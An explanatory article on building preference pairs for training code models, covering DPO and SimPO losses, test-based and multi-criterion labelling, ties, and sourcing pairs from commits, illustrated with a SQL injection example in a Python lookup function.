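# Preference pairs for code models: choosing by security, readability and coding standards

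## What a preference pair for code is and how a model learns from it

A code model is a language model that writes programs in response to requests in ordinary language. Its developers first train it on a large body of existing code and text, then usually on examples of good answers, and often after that on preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same request, with the better one marked. In most early pairs for code, the mark came from running tests, so the better answer was the one that worked. More recent pairs also compare working programs by how secure they are, how easily a colleague can read them, or how closely they follow a written set of rules.

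Take a request for a function `find_user(conn, name)` that looks up a name in an SQLite database and returns that user's id and name, or `None` if there is no such user. One response builds the query by joining strings:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return conn.execute(query).fetchone()
```

Another response uses a parameter:

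```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()
```

Both functions pass a test that stores a user called alice, looks her up, and checks that looking up bob returns `None`. They behave differently under SQL injection, where the caller puts SQL code in the name. The string-joining function pastes the caller's text into the query, so the input `' OR '1'='1` produces a condition that is true for every row, and the caller gets the first user in the table without knowing any name. The parameterised function passes the name to the database as a value, separately from the query, and the database finds no user with that name.

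A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as better than the other. The better one is the chosen response, the worse one the rejected response. The quality that decides between them is the criterion. If the criterion is security, the parameterised function is chosen. If the criterion is passing the test above, the pair is a tie, and a tie has nothing to teach. Whatever applies the criterion is the labeller: a test suite, a program that inspects code, a person, or another language model. (Where several criteria matter, someone also has to decide how they combine, for instance by making the tests a gate that both responses must pass before anyone compares their security.)

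A preference pair is stored as three pieces of text, which are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The reason for the choice is normally absent, so the model has to infer the criterion from the differences between chosen and rejected responses across thousands of pairs. If the secure responses also happen to be longer, length explains the labels just as well as security does.

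SQL injection is listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. A static analyser looks for defects in code without running it. One with a rule against building queries from strings would flag the string-joining function. A linter is a static analyser that mainly checks for style violations and common mistakes, such as unused variables. Many of the rules these tools check come from a coding standard, a written set of rules for code. PEP 8 is the usual standard for Python style, and MISRA C and CERT C restrict how programmers use C in software where safety or security matters.

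### From a label to a probability

The label says only which response won. To train on it, one needs a formula that connects wins to something a model can compute, and the usual choice is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score and derives the chance of winning from the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

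Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

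The formula suits human raters, who disagree with each other and with themselves. It is less suited to a linter, which always gives the same result for the same pair. When labels are that consistent, a wider lead always fits the data better, with no upper limit. People still use the formula because it yields a smooth loss (the quantity that training reduces).

The most direct use is a reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to give a response a numerical score. It is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters, training minimises the average over all pairs of

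$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

with the natural logarithm. Developers then use the scores in two ways. They can generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), or they can run reinforcement learning, in which the code model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on about 300,000 pairs of Python programs. When it picked the best of 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average over several coding benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 49.3%. A perfect picker would have reached 72.3% on the same responses, so the reward model recovered roughly a quarter of the available gain.

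### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal that reinforcement learning from preferences already had: make the expected score high, and pay a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. The penalty has a strength $\beta$. For any scoring function $r$, the best possible model under that goal has a known form:

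$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But solving the equation for the score gives

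$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the code model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,] \big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

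averaged over the pairs, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta$ its parameters. The quantity $h_\theta(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for response $y$, or log-ratio for short; it is positive where the trained model has become more likely than the reference model to write that response. The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

Say $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose training then moves the log-ratio of the parameterised function to +2 and that of the string-joining function to −3. The model is now about seven times as likely as before to write the parameterised function ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and about one twentieth as likely to write the string-joining one. The margin is now $0.1 \times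 (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss has fallen to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

| State of training | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After the change above | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both responses less likely | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Ranking contrary to the label | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 |

The row with −1 and −6 has the same loss as the row above it, even though the chosen response has become less likely than it was. DPO constrains only the difference, which causes some of its side effects. The last row matters for bad labels. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus the margin: 0.50 at the start, 0.38 once the margin is 0.5, and 0.62 when the margin is −0.5. Pairs that the model ranks contrary to their labels therefore get the largest updates. This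 is efficient when the label is right, but it gives extra weight to a wrong label when the model's ranking was right.

The model starts to learn from a preference pair at the first token (a word or fragment of a word) where the two responses differ. A language model writes one token at a time, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. The two `find_user` functions are identical up to the point where one has a question mark and the other a quotation mark. Their log-ratios are also identical up to that point, so they cancel in the margin.

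Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the older method of training on good responses, lacks this cancellation. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) compare its loss with DPO's. The SFT loss is just $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which doesn't include the rejected response. The harm from this omission is less clear than papers on preference training tend to suggest. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tracked a small model during SFT on correct solutions and found that incorrect and slow solutions became more likely along with the correct ones. Yin and colleagues argue that raising the probability of the chosen response must lower that of all others, since probabilities add up to one. That is true once the chosen response is almost certain. Well before then, a near-copy of the chosen response can also become more likely, at the expense of all other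 responses. This could happen with the two database functions, which are near-copies of each other.

### SimPO

Keeping a reference model in memory costs something, and it causes a subtler mismatch. When the finished model writes code, it uses its own probabilities, with no reference model to compare against. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked how often a DPO-trained model gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, and found that it did so for only about half of its own training pairs. Their alternative scores a response by that average directly:

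$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

The symbols are those of DPO, plus $|y|$, the number of tokens in response $y$, and $\gamma$, a target margin. The loss falls below 0.693 only when the chosen response's lead exceeds $\gamma$. It divides by length because every extra token lowers a summed log-probability. Without the division, a chosen response that is longer than the rejected one (because it checks its input first, say) starts at a disadvantage, and training compensates by inflating the probability of long outputs in general.

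Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. These values of $\beta$ are much larger than the 0.1 in the DPO example, but they multiply an average per token, while DPO's multiplies a sum over the whole response. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a chosen response averaging −0.4 per token against −0.6 for the rejected one has a lead of $2.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, which equals the target $\gamma$, so the loss is still 0.693. On two chat benchmarks, SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points (AlpacaEval 2) and up to 7.5 points (Arena-Hard). These results are weak evidence for choosing between the methods for code, where two responses may differ in a single character.

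### Labels from running tests

All of these losses take the label as given. The obvious way to label code is to run it. Before pairs came into use, researchers converted test results directly into numerical rewards. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the rule that CodeRL, a 2022 system, used for reinforcement learning: +1 if the program passes all unit tests, −0.3 if it fails one, −0.6 for a runtime error, and −1 if it does not compile. They object that a program with one syntax error gets the same −1 as a program full of them, and that someone had to make up the values. Preference pairs avoid the second problem because they only require ranking one program above another.

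For their own recipe, they collected programming problems with tests from competition websites and had the model write eight responses to each. They marked responses that passed the tests as chosen and those that failed as rejected, then drew one pair at random per problem, for roughly 3,000 pairs in all. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, DPO on these pairs raised CodeQwen1.5 7B's pass@1 (the expected share of problems that a single generated response solves) from 0.829 to 0.878. That is only about eight more problems, but all twelve scores rose across three models and four benchmarks. Training on the chosen responses alone lowered nine of the twelve, which is decent evidence that the model also learns from the rejected responses.

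Problems with ready-made tests are scarce, so other groups had models write the tests. In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a reference solution and tests for each problem, and discarded both if they were inconsistent. They kept between 42% and 64%, depending on the source of the problems. The model in training then wrote 20 or more solutions per problem. Solutions that passed every test were labelled chosen, those that failed any test were labelled rejected, and code that did not run was left out. *Code-Optimise* (2024) used only about 200 prompts and added a second kind of pair, which compared a fast solution with a slow one. This was an early use of a criterion other than correctness, although the paper lists the difficulty of timing short programs accurately as a limitation.

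If a model writes both the programs and the tests, neither is reliable, so in CodeDPO, Zhang and colleagues use each to score the other. Every program and every test starts with a score of 1. In each round, a program gains from the scores of the tests it passes, and a test gains from the scores of the programs that pass it. After ten rounds, they paired high-scoring programs with low-scoring ones and dropped near-ties, which gave them 93,000 correctness pairs (plus 21,000 for speed) for about 80 dollars. The method is weak when most of the programs are based on the same misreading of the problem and some tests encode it too, because these programs and tests raise each other's scores.

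Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, measured how bad such labels can be. They checked programs chosen using the model's own tests against tests from a much larger model, and only 45.1% passed. A stricter selection, which takes the program that passes the most tests out of several candidates, raised this to 51.9%. These rates are imperfect measures because the larger model's tests also contain errors. When both programs in a pair are broken, the label may reflect no real difference. The share of pairs with wrong or meaningless labels is a dataset's label noise. Training on the original, noisier labels with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses responses individually marked as good or bad, cut a 15-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 72.0% to 62.8%. Training on the stricter selection, with one of the tests appended to each program, raised it to 73.8%. With DPO the gap was narrower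 (70.1% against 74.4%), and on another benchmark, MBPP, the original labels gave slightly better results.

Researchers also disagree about how many tests a chosen program must pass. Zeng and colleagues accepted a chosen program if its pass rate was above 0.8 and more than 0.4 higher than the rejected one's, and they discarded programs that passed nothing, because a missing package can cause that as easily as bad logic. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this rule and got worse reward models than with a strict one, under which a chosen program passes every test and a rejected program fails at least one. The quality of the tests may explain the different choices. Zhu and colleagues used contest problems with verified tests, while Zeng and colleagues used tests that GPT-4o-mini had "imagined" and another model had filtered, so a strict rule would have rejected correct programs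 over a single faulty test.

Much current training skips pairs and rewards the model directly for test results, but the supply of good tests limits this approach too. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model this way on 24,000 verified problems and on a larger synthetic collection, the larger collection gave the lower average, 33.5% against 37.0%. They then returned to pairs, using them with test-based labels to train a reward model that scores new programs without running them. Training with this reward model on the verified problems reached 38.6%. *ACE (2026)* also uses test-labelled data. One model writes both programs and tests meant to break them, and every label follows mechanically from which program passed which test.

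### What passing tests leaves out

A test checks a program's output only on the inputs its writer thought of. The string-joining function would crash on the name O'Brien, so a test with an apostrophe in the input would have caught the flaw. But testers mostly write well-formed inputs, so they tend to miss the malformed ones an attacker would try. Even perfect tests can't measure readability, because renaming every variable to a single letter makes code harder to read without changing any output.

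The effect is visible in reward models trained on test-labelled pairs. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages, labelled for correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They counted how often a reward model scores the better program higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Correctness | Readability | Security |
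|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B (Zeng and colleagues) | 82.5% | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| AceCodeRM-32B (Zeng and colleagues) | 73.7% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| CodeScaler-8B (Zhu and colleagues) | 87.4% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (general-purpose) | 87.3% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

The larger AceCodeRM does no better than chance on security. CodeScaler does much better, but so does a general-purpose reward model of the same size, which suggests that the tests contributed little to CodeScaler's performance on security and readability. Many of the benchmark's labels come from GitHub code changes to which several language models assigned the same purpose, so small gaps in the table deserve little weight, though the drop from correctness to security in the AceCodeRM rows is not small.

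Much code is also hard to run. A contest solution is one file that reads input and prints output, but most working code calls other files, outside libraries, a database or a network service. Paul and colleagues point out that self-contained, executable code is very rare by comparison. In languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at a time, a lone function usually cannot even be compiled. Models can write tests for entire repositories, but with considerable difficulty. To label such code by execution, someone must first recreate the environment each program runs in, which is unnecessary for a labeller that reads the code.

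## Deciding which response counts as better

Once security or readability counts as well as passing tests, the people who build the dataset have to decide what "better" means. They also have to write the decision down, because labellers who each follow their own idea of good code will contradict one another. The written rule has to answer at least these questions:

- Which criteria count, and what measures each of them?
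- Must both responses pass the tests before anyone compares anything else?
- Which response wins when the criteria disagree?
- How large must a difference be to count?
- What happens to ties?

Without some check that the code does its job, the other criteria can reward useless responses. *Mellum* (2025) reports that JetBrains' code-completion model still wrote long-winded code after supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes filled an empty method with a stub that only raises `NotImplementedError`. To fix both faults, its developers had a model judge score outputs for readability and usefulness together. A judge scoring readability alone might well have picked the stub, because a single line is easy to read.

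Where tests exist, they can filter out incorrect code before responses are compared on other qualities. Yin and colleagues gathered solutions to 4,500 programming problems and kept the 120,833 that passed every test. They drew their pairs for speed, simplicity and brevity from these, so a fast program that failed a test could never be the preferred response.

Requiring both responses in a pair to pass a check also limits what the pair can teach. If both must pass the tests, the pair contains no example of failing code. Likewise, a dataset limited to secure responses has no pairs in which secure code is preferred over insecure code. A dataset meant to teach security therefore has to include insecure responses and label them as rejected.

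### Gates and weighted sums

Suppose a model has written four responses to one request. Someone has run the tests, checked for SQL injection, rated readability from 1 to 5 and counted the linter's warnings.

| Response | Tests | Injectable | Readability | Lint warnings | Weighted sum | Rank by gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | yes | 4/5 | 0 | 0.74 | 3 |
| B | pass | no | 2/5 | 3 | 0.72 | 2 |
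| C | fail | no | 5/5 | 0 | 0.60 | 4 |
| D | pass | no | 4/5 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |

The weighted sum gives the tests a weight of 0.4, security 0.2, readability 0.3 and lint 0.1. Each measurement becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the lint value falls evenly from 1 with no warnings to 0 with three. The sums for A and B are then

$$A = 0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 0 + 0.3 \cdot 0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 1 = 0.74$$

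$$B = 0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 0.4 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 0.72$$

A scores 0.12 higher than B on readability and 0.10 higher on lint, which together outweigh B's 0.20 lead on security. A preference pair made from A and B would therefore teach the model to prefer the code that is vulnerable to injection. Each of the four weights looks reasonable on its own, and someone who set them might never notice this result.

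Ordered gates compare the responses on tests first, use security only to break ties, and use readability only to break any ties that remain. C ranks last because it fails a test, and A ranks third because it is vulnerable to injection. D beats B on readability, so the order from best to worst is D, B, A, C.

The two rules disagree on only one of the six possible pairs, A and B, where the criteria conflict. A security weight above 0.22 would be enough to put B ahead here. To put the more secure response ahead in every such pair, the security weight has to exceed the most that readability and lint can contribute together. Readability ratings run from 1/5 to 5/5, a span of 0.8, so with the weights above, the security weight would have to exceed $0.8 \cdot 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.34$. Weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 meet this condition and the matching one for tests, and they produce the order D, B,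 A, C. Weights this steep give tests and security the same priority that gates would, but make that priority harder to see.

A drawback of gates is that they rule out trade-offs between criteria. A response that passes the security gate beats one that fails it, however unreadable the passing response is. Most people would accept that when the failure is an injection flaw. But if readability came before speed, a program that scored one point higher on readability would win even if it ran a hundred times slower. Gates therefore suit yes-or-no conditions better than matters of degree.

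In this example, the weighted sum is no more tolerant of measurement errors than the gates are. If the security check wrongly reports an injection flaw in D, the gates rank D below B and level with A, while D's weighted sum falls from 0.91 to 0.71, which ranks it below both.

Many preference datasets combine several criteria into one score without specifying how much each counts. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese research project on general-purpose language models, describes a model judge that gave most responses a single whole-number score from 1 to 10. The judge's instructions listed usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. How much creativity can make up for lower correctness depends on the judge, and the finished data doesn't show it.

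### A separate label for each criterion

Another option is to keep the criteria separate. The labeller compares A and B once for each criterion, and the dataset stores the criterion with each pair. A and B then give three correctly labelled pairs, with B preferred on security and A preferred on readability and on lint.

The labels contradict each other if the criterion is missing from the prompt. The reward model is then trained on two labels favoring A and one favoring B. For this pair alone, its loss is lowest when it gives A a two-thirds chance of winning, which means scoring A higher than B by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Pooling the pairs therefore brings back the weighted sum, with weights that depend on how many pairs each criterion supplied.

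Stating the criterion removes the contradiction. In the Bradley-Terry formula it becomes one more input, written $c$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c) = \sigma\big(r(x,c,y_1) - r(x,c,y_2)\big)$$

Response A can now score higher than B when the criterion $c$ is readability and lower when $c$ is security. Pairs that train a code model directly can use the same method, with the criterion added to the request. But a model trained this way learns to write secure code when the request mentions security, and most users won't mention it. The developer then has to add the criterion to every request or, for qualities the code should always have, leave it out of the training pairs.

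In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how much naming the criterion helps, using CodeFavor, a set of models trained on code changes and model-written revisions. Each model reads a request, two programs and a one-sentence criterion, in that order, and answers "A" or "B". They tested two of the models, built on the open models Mistral Nemo and Mistral 7B, with a specific criterion, a general one and none. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the better program.

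| Model | Criterion in the prompt | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | specific | 63.0 | 68.8 | 95.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | general | 61.4 | 70.2 | 92.3 | 74.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | empty | 64.8 | 64.5 | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | specific | 59.5 | 69.3 | 91.8 | 73.5 |
| Mistral 7B | general | 58.2 | 65.3 | 91.8 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B | empty | 55.0 | 60.8 | 73.9 | 63.2 |

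Leaving the criterion empty lowered accuracy most on security. On the benchmark's 207 security pairs, Mistral Nemo gave about 26 more wrong answers and Mistral 7B about 37 more. A general criterion prevented most of the losses, including all of Mistral 7B's loss on security. Mistral Nemo's accuracy on correctness, however, rose slightly when the criterion was empty.

These drops probably overstate the value of the criterion. The CodeFavor training format always includes a criterion, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar empty slot in the prompt.

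Paul and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by also training a model without criterion prompts. For their main model, 65% of the training pairs came with exactly one criterion, 20% with all five, and 15% with none. At 8 billion parameters, this model picked the better program in 89.78% of benchmark pairs when the prompt named the relevant criterion. When the prompt listed all five, its accuracy was 88.16%, barely above the 87.88% of the model trained without criterion prompts. So the gain comes from naming the one criterion that applies. The gain was largest for readability (from 82.05% to 86.06%) and smaller for security (from 91.93% to 93.34%).

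A gain of two points is modest, possibly because of how the pairs were chosen. Paul and colleagues removed code changes that served several purposes at once. In the remaining pairs, one program is often better in one obvious respect, so a model can guess the criterion from the difference. A model can't do that with A and B in the invented example, because each is better in some way and only the criterion decides between them. The benefit is likely to be larger on pairs like these, though neither benchmark isolates them.

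A single model can be trained on pairs labelled separately for each criterion. Paul and colleagues also trained one model per criterion and merged them, but the merged model was more than ten points worse than a single model trained on all the pairs without criterion prompts.

### How large a difference must be

Readability ratings and judge scores are uncertain, so a small gap between two responses may be an accident. Say a rater's scores scatter around the true readability with a standard deviation of one point. Two responses that truly differ by one point then come out in the wrong order about 24% of the time. With a true difference of two points the figure is about 8%. A minimum gap, or margin, removes many of these errors at the price of discarding pairs. (It is not the margin in the DPO loss.)

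Builders often pair the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt to get a wide gap in score. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes such a rule, with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. If several responses tie for the top score, a random draw with a fixed seed picks one of them, and if several tie for the bottom score, the draw picks up to two. If every response to a prompt scores 7 or 8, however, the chosen and rejected responses differ by only one point, so this kind of rule still needs a minimum gap to exclude such pairs.

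Responses at opposite extremes of the criterion also tend to differ in other ways. To keep length from explaining the labels, the same rule drops a pair when one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limit would be harmful if brevity were the criterion. For example, Yin and colleagues pair the longest correct solution to each problem with the shortest, so the limit would remove their clearest examples first.

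Code from real edits has no scores, so a minimum score difference can't be used to exclude trivial changes, and the criterion has to be written in words. Liu and colleagues had a model read each code change and answer yes or no to whether it clearly improved the code. The model rejected 8.1% of the changes, including one that let a program keep running when an optional package was missing, which might matter to a user without that package.

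The instructions for making pairs by revising a model's own drafts were to ignore "trivial pitfalls" such as missing type hints, missing docstrings (the descriptions at the top of Python functions) and missing input validation. This is sensible for a general dataset, but reusing the same threshold in a readability or security dataset can remove differences that the model should learn. A missing docstring may be what separates the two responses in a readability pair, and improper input validation has its own entry in the weakness catalogue, CWE-20.

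### What to do with ties

The simplest way to handle a tie is to drop it. Liu and colleagues left ties out of their benchmark because they are ambiguous, and when comparing speed, they used only solutions three places apart in a ranking. They also had three developers look at each pair of responses and choose which they would rather use, with permission to skip ties. The 309 programming tasks yielded only 145 pairs on which the annotators did not conflict, so a rule that keeps only clear cases can discard more than half the data.

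The answer scale affects how many ties appear. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had experts compare pairs of working Python programs on a six-point scale, which had no neutral midpoint because people tend to choose it. Without a midpoint, experts have to label even a real tie as a preference. Agreement between annotators doesn't fully solve this, because three people choosing at random between equally good programs will all pick the same one a quarter of the time. Mokhova and colleagues kept some of the lost information by asking experts who had only a slight preference to explain it in writing, which gave them reasons for 514 items. A dataset builder could treat slight preferences as ties or have someone else review them.

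Ties also affect how one reads an accuracy figure. In the security part of the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, each pair contains a program in which a static analyser found a weakness and a repaired version that the analyser accepted, but developers called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. The scoring counted each of these answers as half right, which gave an accuracy of 59.7%, not far above guessing. These figures imply that developers were right about 87% of the time when they did choose a side. Their low accuracy came mostly from failing to see a difference, and they seldom took the vulnerable program for the safer one. Dropping ties would have left few labels, most of them correct, while forcing a choice would have produced many labels close to random.

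It is also possible to keep a tie as training data by counting it as half a win for each side. With $m$ for the margin in the DPO loss, the loss for a tied pair becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Training then discourages the model from developing a preference between the two responses, beyond whatever preference the reference model already had. This makes sense only for ties that someone has established, such as two functions that both use query parameters. A pair that the annotators merely found too hard to judge says nothing about how the two programs compare.

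### Criteria with and without a verifiable best answer

Yin and colleagues divide criteria by whether anyone can verify that an answer is the best possible one. Correctness meets this condition when it is measured by tests, because no program can do better than passing them all. Speed does not, because a faster program may exist that nobody has found. They use the distinction to predict which training method suits which criterion, but it also affects what a preference label means. If the best answer can be verified, the chosen response can be a final target. Otherwise, the chosen response is only better than the rejected one, and a later candidate may be better still.

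| Criterion | Best answer verifiable, according to Yin and colleagues | What decided their pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | yes | test results |
| Security | yes | a weakness deliberately added to one version |
| Code smells | yes | warnings from Pylint, a Python linter |
| Efficiency | no | number of processor instructions |
| Complexity | no | number of independent paths through the program |
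| Conciseness | no | number of tokens |

All three criteria in the lower half can be measured exactly. Counting tokens, for example, shows which of two programs is shorter, and that is enough to label the pair, although nobody knows how short the shortest correct program would be. The distinction is therefore about whether the best answer can be verified, and a criterion can still give very reliable labels when it can't.

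It is hard to verify that a response is the best possible one for security. Contest problems seldom involve security, so Yin and colleagues planted weaknesses in existing solutions. The comparison is solid because the rejected version has a flaw that the chosen version lacks, but the chosen version may have other flaws that nobody looked for. Verifying that it is the best answer would require ruling out every weakness under every input, which neither a test suite nor a static analyser can do.

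The claim can hold for a single weakness. Once `find_user` passes the name as a parameter, no further rewriting makes it safer against SQL injection through that name. It does not hold for password storage, even within that one weakness. Programs store passwords in a scrambled form computed by a hash function, and a slower function slows an attacker's guessing. Each further slowdown adds some protection but takes more computing time, and there is no natural place to stop. Assigning each CWE number to a group would be more accurate than putting security as a whole in either one.

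Code smells are signs of deeper problems in the code, such as a function that takes too many arguments. The best result in Pylint is zero warnings, which can be verified, but only for a given configuration. By default, Pylint warns about functions with more than five arguments. If a team raises the limit to eight, a function with seven arguments no longer triggers the warning, even though its code hasn't changed. Smells therefore belong in the verifiable group once the project has fixed its settings, although code without warnings can still be hard to maintain.

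Setting a limit can turn an open-ended criterion into one that a program can check, so whether a criterion is checkable depends partly on how it is phrased. Nobody can verify that a solution has the lowest possible complexity, but a program can check that no function contains more than ten independent paths. Coding standards contain many rules of this kind.

### When context reverses the label

Even a careful rule can give the wrong label if the request doesn't say what the code is for. For example, a request might ask for a Python function that returns a random six-digit number, and one response might use the `random` module while another uses `secrets`. If the number is a login code, the response with `secrets` should win, because an attacker who has seen enough output from `random` can predict what comes next. If the number drives a scientific simulation, the response with `random` should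 win, because a researcher can set a starting value and repeat the run exactly, which `secrets` doesn't allow.

Readability depends even more on context. Mokhova and colleagues built 2,944 pairs around four qualities: commenting, modularity, readability and complexity. Both programs in a pair work, and the choice between them is meant to depend on the programmer's experience, the project's requirements or industry conventions. In a survey, 25 programmers confirmed that company and project requirements influence all four qualities. Some of these qualities are easy to measure. Commenting, for example, is measured as the share of lines that are comments, but a higher share isn't necessarily better.

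One of their pairs contains two versions of a Fibonacci function, one with few comments and one with a comment at almost every step. Of three experts, one strongly preferred the heavily commented version, while the other two preferred the sparse one, but not strongly. A majority vote would record the sparse version as better. A teacher preparing material for beginners would have good reason to prefer the heavily commented version, but the stored pair would give the model no information about such readers.

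The most direct remedy is to put the context in the prompt. The random-number pair then becomes two pairs with opposite labels, one for login codes and one for simulations. Training on both teaches the model more than training on either alone, because always using `secrets` no longer fits the data. A coding standard can also supply the context. In C, a recursive function (one that calls itself) is often the most readable way to walk through a tree of data, so it would win many readability comparisons. But MISRA C forbids recursion, so the same function should be rejected in a project that follows that standard. If the label depends on context that nobody knows, it is best to treat the pair as a tie.

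## Obtaining two responses to compare

A labelling rule needs two responses to the same request that differ on the chosen criterion and, ideally, in little else. Dataset builders obtain these pairs in four main ways. They take code from before and after a commit (a recorded change in a project's history), have a strong model revise a weaker model's draft, draw several responses from the model they are about to train, or insert a defect into good code.

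### Code before and after a commit

A commit supplies both responses in a pair, the code before the change and the code after it. Programmers mostly change code to improve it, whether in correctness, security or readability, so the later version is usually better. But a commit contains no prompt, so the dataset builder has to write one. Many commits also improve nothing, or improve several things at once.

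Liu and colleagues handle both problems with a single model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their procedure, Commit-Instruct, has three steps:

1. The model reads the commit message and both versions of the code, and explains the change.
2. It answers yes or no to whether the change clearly improves the code. A "no" discards the commit.
3. For the remaining commits, it writes a request, a one-sentence criterion, a weaker and an improved program based on the two versions, and a short explanation of the difference. The improved program becomes the chosen response.

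This turned 22,469 Python commits into 20,641 pairs. In one commit, a programmer replaced file-format strings such as `'image/jpeg'` with named constants, and the model classed the change as an improvement in readability and maintainability.

Rewriting both versions removes unrelated parts of the file and puts the two sides in the same style, but it can also change what the code does. In the file-format commit, the original method calls the conversion it looks up, while both rewritten functions only return it. This does no harm as long as both sides change in the same way. If the model had dropped the call from only one side, the pair would contain a bug unrelated to its criterion.

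Paul and colleagues use more filters and keep the developers' own code. Their pipeline for Themis runs as follows:

1. Query a public archive of GitHub for commits that change a single file in an openly licensed repository. The query skips merges and throwaway messages such as "wip" and "yolo".
2. Have open models draw up search terms for each criterion, such as "sql injection" for security and "dead code" for readability. Use the commits that match to train one classifier per criterion, and let the classifiers pick out further commits with high confidence.
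3. Keep only changes that maintainers merged through a pull request (a proposed change that others can review) and that nobody later reverted. The project needs at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.
4. Ask several models to rate each change from 1 to 5 for how much it improves the code by the criterion and how little else it alters. Drop the change unless they agree on a single purpose.
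5. Have a model write a request that fits both versions, in one of five styles ranging from a search query to a graduate assignment.

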